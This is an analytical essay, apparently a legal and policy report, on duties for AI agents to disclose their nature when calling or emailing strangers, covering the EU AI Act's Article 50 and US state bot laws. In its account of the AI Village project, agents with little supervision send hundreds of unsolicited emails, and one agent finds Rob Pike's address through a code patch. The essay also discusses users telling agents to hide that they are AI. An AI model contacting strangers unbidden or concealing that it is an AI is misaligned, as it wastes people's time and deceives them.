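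Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found something similar with AI labels. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge news posts with pictures, some of them AI-generated. People correctly rejected slightly more of the false posts with AI pictures when the pictures were labelled (84.9%) than when they weren't (82.1%). But people who saw labels were also more likely to believe false posts with real photographs and to doubt true posts with AI pictures. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true posts from false ones. One group relied on the labels even though some were wrong or missing.

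These people treated "AI-generated" as if it meant "false", and some seem to have treated the lack of a label on a picture as a reason to believe the post. A recipient could make a similar mistake by assuming that a caller who doesn't mention being an AI is a person, and then trusting the caller more for that reason. The assumption becomes more reasonable as more agents disclose, but the extra trust is risky even when the caller is a person, since people also make false claims to get refunds.

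No study has yet measured either step with phone calls or emails. Posts with pictures are a loose comparison, because viewers see labelled and unlabelled posts side by side, while a host takes one call at a time. If the effect carries over, it would benefit fraudsters who ignore the rule and private users whose agents don't disclose that they are AI. Telling recipients that a missing disclosure doesn't prove they are dealing with a human might not be enough, because explaining the labels didn't remove the implied truth effect for news stories.

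## Whom could a general disclosure duty harm?

If hosts learn to hang up on artificial voices, they will sometimes hang up on a person. Someone who lost her speech after a stroke may type what she wants to say and have software read it aloud in a natural voice. On the phone she may sound much like an AI booking agent. A rule covering every AI-generated voice would make her tell the host that an AI is calling, even though she is the one calling.

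### Callers who speak through an AI voice

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, tried to avoid this problem in August 2024, when it proposed that callers using an AI-generated voice should say so at the start of each call. Its notice in the Federal Register included an exemption for people with a speech or hearing disability who use AI, or any other technology, to communicate by phone.

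These callers need an exemption even without a new disclosure rule, because US law already restricts calls that use an artificial voice. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI voices count as artificial, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Proposes New Rules for AI-Generated Calls and Texts* (2024). Under a strict reading of that ruling, the stroke survivor needs a friend's consent before she calls his mobile.

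The proposed exemption has several conditions:

- The caller has a speech or hearing disability and uses the technology to help her communicate.
- She is present on the call and communicating.
- The call contains no advertising or telemarketing.
- If she phones a mobile, the recipient doesn't pay for the call. The statute requires this, though the FCC thought it unreasonable to expect disabled callers to check.

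The FCC proposed no limit on the number of calls, because a limit could cut people off from basic telephone service and would require them to keep count. It decided not to ask for proof of disability, which it called "potentially burdensome and a potential privacy invasion". It asked whether scammers might abuse the exemption. Requiring the caller to be present should help limit such abuse, because a person can hold only one conversation at a time.

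I think the exemption is right, but a better-drafted duty wouldn't need it, because it would depend on who decides what to say rather than on what produces the sound. The stroke survivor chooses every sentence, so the host is dealing with her, not with an AI. The FCC considered a similar approach, defining "artificial voice" to exclude assistive technology, but worried that this would create a loophole for telemarketers.

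The exemption doesn't cover a deaf user who sends an agent to book a table and isn't on the call. She may have just as good a reason for not phoning, but the host is dealing with an AI. Her agent should disclose that it is an AI, but it shouldn't have to explain why she uses one. Software that expands three typed words into a full sentence is a harder case. If she can see the sentence and stop it, it seems fair to treat it as hers.

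### Is it unfair to hang up on an AI?

Users without a disability can also be harmed. Maria Jensen wants a table and will turn up and pay for it, but the duty requires her agent to say that it is not human, which may lead the host to hang up. In the truck-driver experiment, disclosure reduced the number of responses the caller received by about 13%. If the host hangs up, Maria can phone the restaurant herself, but someone who stammers, speaks the local language badly or works throughout the restaurant's opening hours may not be able to.

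The usual reply is that the host is refusing a method of contact, not a customer. A restaurant that only takes bookings online also turns away everyone who phones, and few people would call that discrimination. The host would have given Maria the same table if she had made the call herself. An agent that conceals that it is an AI gets the booking by taking away the host's choice of which methods of contact to accept.

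A rule that treats everyone alike can still shut out people who have no other way to use a service, and discrimination law in many countries recognises this. A restaurant that hangs up on AI callers does little harm if it also takes bookings by text or online, but it excludes some disabled customers altogether if it takes them only by phone. A phone-only restaurant should offer another channel or take the call. Disguising the agent would help those customers only until staff learned to spot it. The case for requiring recipients to take the call is much stronger for a clinic or a benefits office than for a restaurant, because people can't easily go elsewhere.

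A disclosure rule could be lopsided when the company being called also uses bots. The FCC's 2024 proposal covers only outgoing calls, because the statute behind it doesn't cover technology that answers incoming ones. If Maria's agent phoned an airline's customer service line, a rule like that could require her agent, but not the airline's bot, to disclose that it isn't human. The natural remedy is to require both to disclose.

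A company's own use of bots matters more when it wants to refuse a call from one. An airline that makes customers explain their problems to software can't reasonably refuse to deal with a customer's agent just because it is software. The airline may have a narrower reason, such as needing to check that the agent has permission to discuss the booking, and it can ask for proof of that. A plumber who answers his own phone can refuse to talk to a bot without being inconsistent, because he has never made anyone talk to one.

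### What disclosure reveals about the user

An agent that says it is an AI reveals that the user has delegated the call, and the recipient may guess why. A pharmacist who knows a customer's voice might wonder whether the customer now has trouble speaking. A landlord might infer that a tenant can't speak the language. For most users, however, disclosure reveals very little, because people delegate calls for many reasons, probably most often because they dislike phoning. It will reveal even less as more people use agents.

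Requiring an agent to name its user is more intrusive than requiring it to say that it is an AI. Suppose Maria wants to know what a clinic charges for an HIV test, or whether an employment lawyer takes cases against her employer. She could call and ask without giving her name. If her agent has to open with "I'm calling for Maria Jensen", it tells the clinic or lawyer something she would have kept private, and they may record it.

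An agent shouldn't have to reveal more about its user than a human caller would in the same conversation. A caller can ask about prices without giving a name, but usually has to give one to make a booking or to arrange a repair, since the tradesman will want to know whom to charge. In less clear cases, the agent can say that it is calling for a private customer and name the service that runs it. Someone with a complaint could then go to the service, which knows who the user is. This keeps the user's identity from the recipient, but the service still learns about every enquiry.

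A user who has an AI correct her emails but checks and sends them herself has less to fear. If the duty applies only when the recipient is dealing with an AI, she wouldn't have to reveal that she writes poorly.

### Compelled speech

In the United States, a disclosure duty must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. For example, the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire couldn't make a driver display the state's motto, "Live Free or Die", on his number plate.

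Courts are more lenient about requirements to disclose facts in advertising and other commercial speech. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision, the government may make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if this is reasonably related to preventing deception. "This call is from an AI" seems to meet this test easily, since it is short, true and corrects a likely mistake.

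Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, argue that it is harder than it looks. They accept that some disclosure laws would be constitutional and suggest that legislatures start with commercial bots. They object to a single rule for all bots in all settings, for three reasons:

- The government needs a good reason for each kind of speech that it regulates, and consumer protection is no reason to label art. One of their examples is @MagicRealismBot, a Twitter account that posts story ideas. Some artists want their readers to wonder whether a bot is writing.
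- Enforcement may expose anonymous speakers. If someone accuses a person of being an undisclosed bot, the easiest way for her to prove otherwise is to reveal who she is.
- Once every bot carries a label, platforms and foreign governments can block all of them at once.

The first reason hardly applies to a booking call, because the host isn't an audience and no artistic project depends on her confusion. For private agents, the weight of the third reason depends on who filters the calls. A restaurant that filters out AI calls is only declining them faster, but a phone company that filtered them out for everyone would also cut off users who depend on an agent.

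The second reason is stronger now than in 2019. Lamo and Calo wrote that people could still show they were human by holding a conversation, but warned that this wouldn't last. AI models have since passed the Turing test in text. People whose speech sounds unusual, including some of the disabled callers the FCC wanted to protect, are the most likely to be falsely accused of being AI on the phone. Lamo and Calo suggest that a platform or another third party could confirm that a speaker is human without identifying them.

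Whether anonymity deserves this protection depends on the message. Suppose Maria has an agent email her neighbours an unsigned criticism of the mayor. In 1960 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that handbills must carry a name and address, and in 1995 it struck down a similar Ohio law on campaign leaflets, because people with unpopular views may face retaliation. Requiring the agent to name Maria would conflict directly with those decisions, but requiring it to say only that it is an AI would conflict with them much less, unless the mayor used the rule to find out who sent the emails.

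A company that phones to sell double glazing has no comparable reason to hide. The customer may pay because of the call and needs to know whom to hold responsible. Election campaigns are an intermediate case, because the Supreme Court has also upheld laws that require campaign advertisers to identify themselves.

Private users' agents don't clearly belong to either group. Courts usually define commercial speech as speech that proposes a commercial transaction. A booking call does that, although the speaker is the buyer and courts developed the definition in cases about sellers. Maria's request for career advice proposes no transaction, so a duty that covered it might face a stricter test. A legislature could put the duty on the developer, which sells the agent as a product, but a court might not treat the agent's opening words as the developer's commercial speech.

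In October 2025 a federal court in New York rejected a challenge to another compulsory notice, which shops must display when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. The court called the notice "necessarily accurate" because only shops that set prices this way have to display it (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). A notice that a caller is an AI would also be accurate, because only AI callers would have to give it. The retailers' appeal was pending by February 2026, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026).

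In March 2026 a Los Angeles judge refused to suspend a California law that makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data. He found that the developer xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win its free speech argument (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). That case has also gone to appeal.

Colorado lost a similar case in November 2025, when a judge blocked its law requiring social media companies to warn minors about alleged effects on their health. AEI's *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech* explains that he applied the strictest test largely because the notices weren't commercial speech, since they advertised nothing and proposed no transaction.

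The word "uncontroversial" has also become a bigger obstacle. Lawfare traces this to a 2018 Supreme Court decision that struck down notices California had required from pregnancy centres, because abortion is a controversial topic. Few people would dispute "I'm an AI". A warning that the AI may be trying to manipulate the listener is easier to attack, because the user can say that it isn't true of her agent. This is a problem for legislators because the bare label did almost nothing in the persuasion experiments, while some of the fuller warnings worked.

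Lawyers who want a narrow disclosure law disagree about what it should cover. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment’s Threat Model* recommends California's 2018 bot law, which covers only sales and elections, as a possible template. *I Smell a Bot* would widen the law's commercial part and avoid singling out political content. In Stanford CIS's *A California law now means chatbots have to disclose they’re not human*, Calo doubts that anyone can reliably classify bots with unpredictable output as commercial or political.

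On balance, the free-speech objection is strong against a duty to label everything a bot publishes and against making political speakers give their names, but weak against a duty to tell a business that the caller is an AI.

### The email to Rob Pike

An agent can still harm recipients when it discloses everything. On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text standard, got an email thanking him for his work. The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", the signature named the project behind it, AI Village, and a notice at the bottom said he was interacting with an AI system. Pike wrote on social media that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

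AI Village gives AI agents computers, email accounts and a goal, and lets them work with little supervision. That week's goal was to do random acts of kindness. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) reconstructed the events from the project's published logs. The agent itself chose Pike and found his address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes. It had already thanked two other well-known programmers that morning, and it sent all three emails within half an hour.

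AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own page, reports hundreds of unsolicited emails between 22 and 26 December and only one confirmed warm reply, from a business that repairs cane chairs. An AI wrote that account and it may contain errors, but other recipients certainly objected. In *Thanks AI!*, Rich Hickey replied to a similar email about his programming language, Clojure, by mocking "the best wishes of an idiot robot".

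The email Pike received would do well under any disclosure rule, because he knew at once that it came from an AI. Knowing this seems to have been much of what offended him, and he objected to getting the email at all. He might have been pleased by an email that hid its origin until he found out, but that is a weak argument for concealment.

Willison objected that the project let agents write to strangers without a person reviewing the messages. He thinks a human should still be the one to decide whether to take up a stranger's time. He also noticed that some people blamed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models but had nothing to do with the experiment. Naming the model can therefore mislead people about who is responsible, and the signature should have named the project first.

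Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, replied that the emails had probably wasted very little time, but that people had reacted worse than the team expected. The team told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails.

### What limits on consent and volume would add

Disclosure comes too late to prevent this kind of harm, because recipients get it only after they open the email or pick up the phone. It also doesn't limit how many messages an agent sends. Lamo and Calo make the same point about political bots, which can still flood a discussion when everyone knows they are bots. If Maria's agent writes to 200 engineers and each spends two minutes on the email, she has used almost seven hours of other people's time for perhaps a minute of her own.

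A consent rule would stop the agent before it made contact. On 26 December, AI Village adopted a strict one that bars agents from emailing anyone who hasn't written to them first. That suits a project with no particular need to write to anybody, but as a general rule it would ban Maria's single, carefully chosen request for advice along with the other 199. Applied to phone calls, it would also ban most bookings.

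A looser version could treat a published business number as an invitation to call about that business. A restaurant advertises its number to get bookings, so an agent may call to make one until the restaurant objects. Pike's address was also technically public, but only as a by-product of his writing code, which did not invite software to send him thank-you letters.

Opt-outs are weak when recipients must opt out of each caller separately, because every caller can still call once. A restaurant would have this problem with a dozen competing booking services unless one refusal covered them all. The same problem could arise with political calls in the US, where the law bans most calls with artificial voices to mobile phones unless the recipient has consented. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, has asked the FCC to waive this for political callers, arguing that the rules dampen free speech,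 according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The FCC's only Democratic commissioner, Anna Gomez, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". The group offers limits on calls and a right to opt out, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), and the request was still pending on 20 October.

Volume limits also need to count contacts per recipient, not just per user. A cap of ten strangers a day per user would have stopped Maria's 200 emails but still let her phone several plumbers. It wouldn't help a popular restaurant that gets one call each from 500 users on a Friday evening, because none of them has exceeded the cap. Only a limit on calls to the same recipient would help, and a provider can enforce that only across its own users.

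US law already combines these limits for some artificial-voice calls. When the FCC exempts a class of these calls from the consent rule, it must specify who may call, whom they may call and how many times they may call each recipient. Similar rules for private agents would help Pike more than any wording of the notice in his email.

Opt-outs and contact limits would still need disclosure to work, since a recipient can't opt out of AI contact, or report an agent that exceeds its limit, without knowing that it is an AI and who runs it. Dan Abramov, another programmer on the agents' list, replied to the agent that had emailed him and asked it to tell "the entire village" that spam isn't kindness. He could ask this because the agent had disclosed in its email that it belonged to a group of agents.

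## What does EU law require of an agent that contacts a stranger?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design any AI system "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. Under Article 50(5), they must get this information clearly and no later than the first interaction, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 50*. The article does not limit how many strangers an agent may contact.

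The European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 explicitly cover agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate or buy things for someone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that, under the draft version, it makes no difference whether the agent is communicating with its user or a third party. EU law therefore applies much more directly to private users' agents than most of the experiments do.

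### When the duty applies

The Commission divides Article 50(1) into four conditions, and the duty applies only if a system meets all of them:

- It is an AI system. Traditional out-of-office replies and quick answers that follow fixed rules don't count.
- It is intended to interact. People can send it something and it can respond to what they sent. A single question and answer is enough, by phone or email, and the AI may be the one that starts.
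- It interacts directly. The AI communicates with the person itself, and not through a human who properly reviews its words and sends them.
- It interacts with natural persons, meaning human beings. An employee counts even when she is acting for a company, so the rule protects restaurant hosts and support workers.

The rule doesn't cover an agent that exchanges data only with other software. But a provider often can't know in advance whether a person or a machine will answer its agent. In that case, the Commission says, the provider must build and instruct the agent to disclose wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. So a company that sells a general-purpose agent can't avoid this duty by saying it never expected the agent to phone anyone.

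### Who owes the duty

Article 50(1) binds only providers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A hotel chain that buys a finished agent to phone its suppliers is a deployer, so it has no duty under Article 50(1). Neither does a person who has an agent book a table for her.

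Maria's exemption for personal use has limited effect, because Article 50 requires deployers only to tell people when they use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features, and to label deepfakes and some published text. The exemption would matter if her agent phoned the restaurant in a copy of her own voice. That could well be a deepfake, which a business would have to label but Maria would not.

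A freelance designer who used such a voice to find clients would have to label it, because the Commission treats freelance work, and anything else that regularly earns a person money, as professional. Maria's email asking an engineer for career advice is harder to classify, since looking for a job is neither a hobby nor a business. Either way, the agent's provider must still make sure the engineer knows he is dealing with an AI.

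The rule also binds providers outside the EU if they offer the agent on the EU market or if people use its output in the EU. An American tourist's agent that phones a restaurant in Rome probably falls under the rule if its provider built it to call European numbers. It probably doesn't if the tourist bypassed a block on such calls, because the Commission says unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU shouldn't by itself bind a foreign provider.

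Several companies may be involved in one call. Those that supply only the underlying model have no duty under Article 50, though the Commission encourages them to help. A company that modifies another's system and puts the result into service under its own name becomes the provider of the new system. Some agents have a second agent make the call, as CALL-E's customers do. The Commission's rule covers such chains, so the first agent's provider can't safely assume that only the calling service is responsible for disclosure.

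### Why the December 2026 date changes nothing for recipients

A different duty, in Article 50(2) of the AI Act, requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, sound, images and video. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to comply for systems already on the market before 2 August.

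A phone agent generates speech and talks to people, so it has to both mark its speech as AI-generated and tell people that it is an AI. The Commission says that the extra time for such systems covered only the marking duty. An agent launched in 2024 therefore had to start telling people it was an AI on 2 August 2026, the same date that applied to new agents.

The duty to inform people and the duty to mark AI-generated content are easy to confuse. One answer in the European Commission's FAQ page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, describes the duty to inform but gives the number of the marking rule. The code of practice on AI-generated content, which more than 180 organisations had signed by early August, could cause similar confusion. It covers marks and labels on content but not how an agent introduces itself, so a restaurant cannot tell from a company's signature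 what the company's agent will say on the phone.

### Disclosing the user

The Commission says in paragraph 31 of its guidelines that agents must disclose both that they are artificial and "the person on whose behalf they are acting". Its reasons are that people should know who delegated the task and that someone should be accountable for what the agent does.

Article 50 itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. Neither Article 50(5) nor the Commission's page of questions and answers mentions the user. The guidelines are non-binding, and the Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Article means.

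The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, still give the Commission's reading some support. They list preventing impersonation and fraud among the purposes of the transparency rules, and an agent that hides its user makes both easier. But a fine would have to rest on a breach of the Article, and it is hard to read "you are interacting with an AI system" as "you are interacting with Maria Jensen's AI system". A provider whose agent discloses that it is an AI, but not who its user is, would probably have a good defence.

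Ignoring paragraph 31 could still be risky for providers. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, the guidelines are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. A provider that leaves out the user may have to defend that choice to an authority that starts from the Commission's view.

It is also unclear how much an agent must reveal about its user. Google's "on behalf of a user" may not be enough, because the Commission's phrase "the person" suggests a name. A name makes sense for a booking, where the host needs one anyway, but paragraph 31 has no exception for simple enquiries. Read literally, it would require Maria's agent to identify her even when it asks a clinic what an HIV test costs. A court or authority could avoid this by accepting "a private customer" as enough, at least until the user wants to make an appointment.

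### What counts as telling someone

Providers may choose how to tell people, but the notice must be explicit about the system's "artificial, non-human nature". The table shows how the Commission treats some common methods.

| What the recipient hears or sees | Is it enough? |
|---|---|
| A voice that says at the start "This is an AI-powered assistant" | Yes |
| An AI label at the top of an email | Yes |
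| A distinctive tone at the start of a call | Not by itself |
| The word "assistant", with no mention of AI | No, because it is ambiguous |
| "This system uses LLMs" | No, because it names only the technology |
| A notice in the terms and conditions or behind a link | No |
| A watermark or other mark that only software can read | No |

It is harder to tell whether some real notices comply. Google's sample calls use "This is an automated service", which might fail because the Commission wants notices to be easy to understand, and a host could mistake the call for a recorded message. Adding "AI" would remove the doubt. Google offers these calls only in the United States, so it hasn't faced the question in Europe.

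The email that angered Rob Pike had its AI notice at the bottom. The Commission's example has the label at the top, and the Commission says that a notice people can easily miss isn't clear enough. A footer under a long email might therefore not comply. The email to Pike would probably have complied anyway, because the sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", which a programmer would recognise as an AI model, though many other recipients wouldn't.

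An agent that has disclosed that it is an AI may presumably still say "um", because the Commission objects to human-like features that may mislead people, and a clear opening notice makes that much less likely. But the Commission also wants providers to avoid deception throughout the interaction, so an agent that says it is an AI and then talks about having children would go against this.

One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission worries that people will start to overlook notices if they see too many, so it asks providers to keep them proportionate. It expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health or financial advice, complaints handling, and conversations with children or other vulnerable people. At key steps, such as when they ask for authorisation or report back, agents must also remind their own users that they are AI.

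Providers must also make sure that an agent discloses what it is when someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about it. Siri's old reply that it could "neither confirm nor deny" its existential status would no longer be acceptable. The part of the rule about confusion is more demanding than a ban on lying, because it requires the agent to notice a misunderstanding that nobody has stated.

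### When no notice is necessary

Providers don't have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious, in the circumstances, to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This standard resembles the "average consumer" in EU consumer law. The provider has to work out who is likely to encounter its system and what an average member of that audience would notice, and be able to defend its answer.

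The Commission would limit this exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt". People's general awareness that chatbots and agents exist isn't enough. The Commission's examples of systems that qualify include coding assistants available only to professional developers and computer-controlled characters in a single-player video game. The provider can't use the exception where the public, including children or people with disabilities, may encounter the system and find it less obvious that they are dealing with an AI.

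Agents that contact strangers will rarely qualify. In the listening tests described earlier, people sometimes took even the least convincing AI voice for human, although they knew that some of the voices were artificial. Text agents are even less likely to qualify, because readers often can't distinguish AI writing from human writing. Adding a one-sentence disclosure to the opening would be easier for a provider than proving that a robotic voice makes the AI obvious.

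EU law also exempts systems that are legally authorised to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, subject to safeguards for other people's rights. An AI that poses as a buyer in a police investigation might qualify. An agent that a private user sends to trap a suspected swindler wouldn't, because no law authorises it. The exemption also doesn't cover systems that the public can use to report crimes, such as a police chatbot.

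The AI Act excludes systems developed only for scientific research, so a system built solely to study whether people can tell it from a human doesn't have to disclose what it is. An experiment like the one on Reddit might therefore be exempt from Article 50 if its system served no other purpose, though research ethics rules would still apply. A company that tests its booking agent on real restaurants before launch has a weaker claim to an exemption, because the separate exclusion for product testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

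### The booking call, the cold email and the refund dispute

For a booking call, a single sentence can meet both of the Commission's demands: "Hello, I'm an AI assistant calling for Maria Jensen, who'd like a table for two." If the host passes the phone to her manager, the agent should tell him too, because the deadline in Article 50(5) applies separately to each person who deals with the system. If the host ends with "lovely, see you at eight", she may think she has been talking to the diner. The agent should then say again that it is an AI and that Maria is the one coming.

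A cold email from the agent may not count as interaction. Suppose the agent writes to the engineer without showing Maria the text, and his answer goes to a mailbox that only she reads. A provider could argue that Article 50(1) doesn't apply because he can't have an exchange with the agent. The Commission would probably disagree, because it says interaction includes AI messages that prompt a human to respond, and it uses an email from an AI agent as an example of where a label should go. If the agent can answer his reply, the duty almost certainly applies. If Maria wrote the first email herself and the agent takes over later, the notice is due with the agent's first answer.

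In a refund dispute, the agent often reaches the company's own bot first. No one needs a notice until a support worker takes over the chat, and she might not scroll up and see one the agent sent earlier. The agent can't add a banner to the company's chat window, so it has to put the disclosure in its messages.

Reminders are also most likely to be necessary in disputes, since the Commission lists complaints handling among the riskier settings. The Commission was probably thinking of customers who might be misled by a company's bot. When the customer uses the bot, the company's employee has less to lose personally, but the company could still pay out on a false story. A reminder seems reasonable if the dispute continues for days or a new employee takes over.

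### If the user orders the agent to keep quiet

Maria might tell her agent not to mention that it is an AI. The Commission says providers must make sure people are informed consistently throughout a system's life, whoever uses it. This seems to imply that an agent would breach the Article if it obeyed Maria or came with a switch for turning disclosure off, and that its provider would be responsible.

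Article 50(1) requires a certain design but doesn't say how well that design must resist a determined user. Maria could, for example, tell the agent that the call is a rehearsal with an actor. The July 2026 amendments are more specific about robustness in their ban on AI systems that make fake nude images of real people. A provider whose system isn't meant to make such images must have reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse, including attempts to bypass those safeguards without significant technical change.

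A court could borrow that test for disclosure. An agent would then fail if a one-line instruction could stop it from disclosing, and pass if a skilled user would have to re-engineer it. But a court could also conclude that legislators would have put such a test in Article 50 if they had wanted one. Borrowing the test seems better, because a disclosure duty that any user can cancel with a sentence would do very little for recipients.

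Maria wouldn't breach Article 50 by giving the order. Her exemption doesn't cover other laws, so she may be committing fraud under national law if she has the agent falsely claim that a delivery arrived broken to get a refund. Telling it to hide that it is an AI when it books a table is unlikely to be fraud. EU law on unfair commercial practices doesn't protect the restaurant either, because it covers only how businesses treat consumers.

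### If the user builds the agent

A user with some technical skill can download an open-source agent or assemble one from components instead of using a commercial one. Whoever releases a finished open-source agent must still build in disclosure, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50. But the Commission says that people who release only components, such as a model or a calling tool, have no obligations under that Article. If a user assembles an agent from such components, only she could count as its provider.

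It is unsettled whether a hobbyist who runs her own agent counts as a provider under the EU's AI Act. The definition includes individuals, and one of the Commission's examples of a provider is an organisation that develops a chatbot for its own use. The personal-use exemption wouldn't help her, because it removes only the duties of deployers. If she is a provider, she must make her agent disclose that it is an AI or risk a fine meant for companies.

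However, a provider must also put the system on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, and the script on Maria's laptop may not have a name. It would also be strange to exempt her from a deployer's duties because her use is private but hold her to a manufacturer's. These are good reasons not to treat her as a provider, but then nobody would have to tell the engineer that he is dealing with an AI. This gap will affect more people as agents become easier to build.

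Maria might also take a finished open-source agent and delete the line that makes it disclose. The person who released it could fairly say that the original complied. According to the Commission, a company that retrains an existing system and puts it into service under its own name becomes a provider, but Maria isn't a company, and deleting a line is a much smaller change than retraining.

### Authorities and complaints

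The authority that enforces Article 50 depends largely on who made the agent's underlying model. The European Union's July amendments give the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, sole responsibility for most systems whose provider, or another company in its group, also made the underlying model. The Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those used by EU institutions.

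The AI Office would therefore normally handle cases involving an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model, while a national authority would handle those involving a start-up's booking agent that runs on OpenAI's model. A restaurant host who gets a call can hardly know which kind of agent it came from, and so which authority is responsible.

She can complain without having suffered any loss. Article 85 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the rules complain to the relevant authority, which must take the complaint into account in its supervision. A restaurant association could therefore collect its members' experiences and complain on their behalf. The AI Office has opened an online form for complaints about the systems it supervises, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act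 rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

If a national authority suspects a breach by a provider that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to step in. The Office must say within four months whether it will. It can demand information, inspect a company's premises and order access to its systems. It can also accept binding promises from the provider instead of ruling that there was a breach. This might be sensible when an agent's opening sentence is merely unclear.

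### Fines

A provider that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. The July amendments extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the medium-sized category. The table shows the maximum fine for three invented providers.

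| Provider | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Large company, turnover €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |
| Large company, turnover €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
| Small firm, turnover €4 million | €120,000 | €120,000 |

Read literally, the rule sets a maximum fine of zero for a start-up with no turnover in the previous year. That would be a weakness, because a new company can place many calls before it earns anything. But authorities aren't limited to fines. The AI Office, for example, can order a provider to correct its agent, and can impose daily penalties if it doesn't.

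Fines may be far below these limits. They must be proportionate, and the Commission expects authorities to consider how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate and how well the provider cooperated. A provider that built its agent to deny being an AI would deserve a much larger fine than one whose agent put the notice in the wrong part of an email.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The first reported enforcement of the Act under the new powers has not concerned callers who hide that they are AI. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 1 September the Commission sent more than 30 AI companies requests for information about safety, security and copyright. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on a test of the rules that was also unrelated to such callers.

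Searches of the news have turned up no case under Article 50, but an authority may investigate without announcing it, and the duty is only four months old. Some countries may also not be ready to enforce it. When the rules took effect, the Commission warned that enforcement would depend on member states properly designating their authorities and giving them enough resources.

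## What do laws in the United States and other countries require?

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 50 of the EU AI Act. An AI agent that contacts someone there may have to comply with a federal ban on deceptive business practices, a 1991 law on artificial voices in phone calls, and several state laws on bots. Legislators wrote most of the state laws to protect customers from companies, so they often don't apply when the customer is the one using the bot.

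### State laws on bots

The table compares the main state laws. The last two take effect in January 2027.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Who must disclose | When | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2019 | Using a bot online with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content and bring about a sale or sway a vote | Anyone using the bot | No set time | The law names no one; regulators and private plaintiffs may try the state's unfair competition law |
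| New Jersey, 2020 | Using an online bot in connection with selling or advertising goods or real estate, or to win votes | Anyone using the bot | At the outset | The state; $2,500 for a first offence, $5,000 for a second, $10,000 for each later one |
| Maine, 2025 | Using a chatbot in trade with a consumer in a way that may make a reasonable consumer think it is human | Anyone using the chatbot | No set time | The attorney general, under the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act |
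| Utah, as amended in 2025 and 2026 | A clear question from the other person in a consumer transaction, or a high-risk service from a licensed professional | Suppliers and licensed professionals | On request; at the start for professionals | The state's consumer protection division; up to $2,500 per violation |
| Colorado, 2027 | Using an automated system that materially influences a decision about someone's job, home, credit, insurance, health care, education or public benefits | The business using the system | Before the decision; a public notice is enough | The attorney general only |
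| California's AB 1609, 2027 | Using a customer service chatbot that is likely to make a reasonable person think it is human | Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue | No set time | Public prosecutors only; up to $5,000, then $10,000 |

Under the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* (2019), a person breaks California's law only if they hide that a bot is a bot in order to knowingly deceive someone about the content of the message. Suppose Maria Jensen's agent haggles over a used car in a dealer's web chat, poses as a human, and truthfully states what she can afford. Maria probably hasn't broken the law, because the agent misled the dealer about being human but not about the offer. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) adds that the required intent will often be hard to prove.

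The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) doesn't require intent to mislead. The test is only whether a reasonable consumer might be misled, and DLA Piper notes that nobody has to prove that a consumer actually was. The law covers speech as well as text, so it applies to phone calls. But it protects only consumers, and a restaurant host who takes a booking or a support worker who handles a refund is serving a consumer rather than acting as one.

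The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019) comes closest to covering a private user's agent, because the user doesn't have to be a seller and the recipient doesn't have to be a consumer. If the car dealer is in New Jersey, Maria's agent would have to say at the start of the chat that it is a bot. A refund dispute over a faulty kettle is arguably also "in connection with the sale" of merchandise. The law doesn't cover phone calls, because it applies only to online bots.

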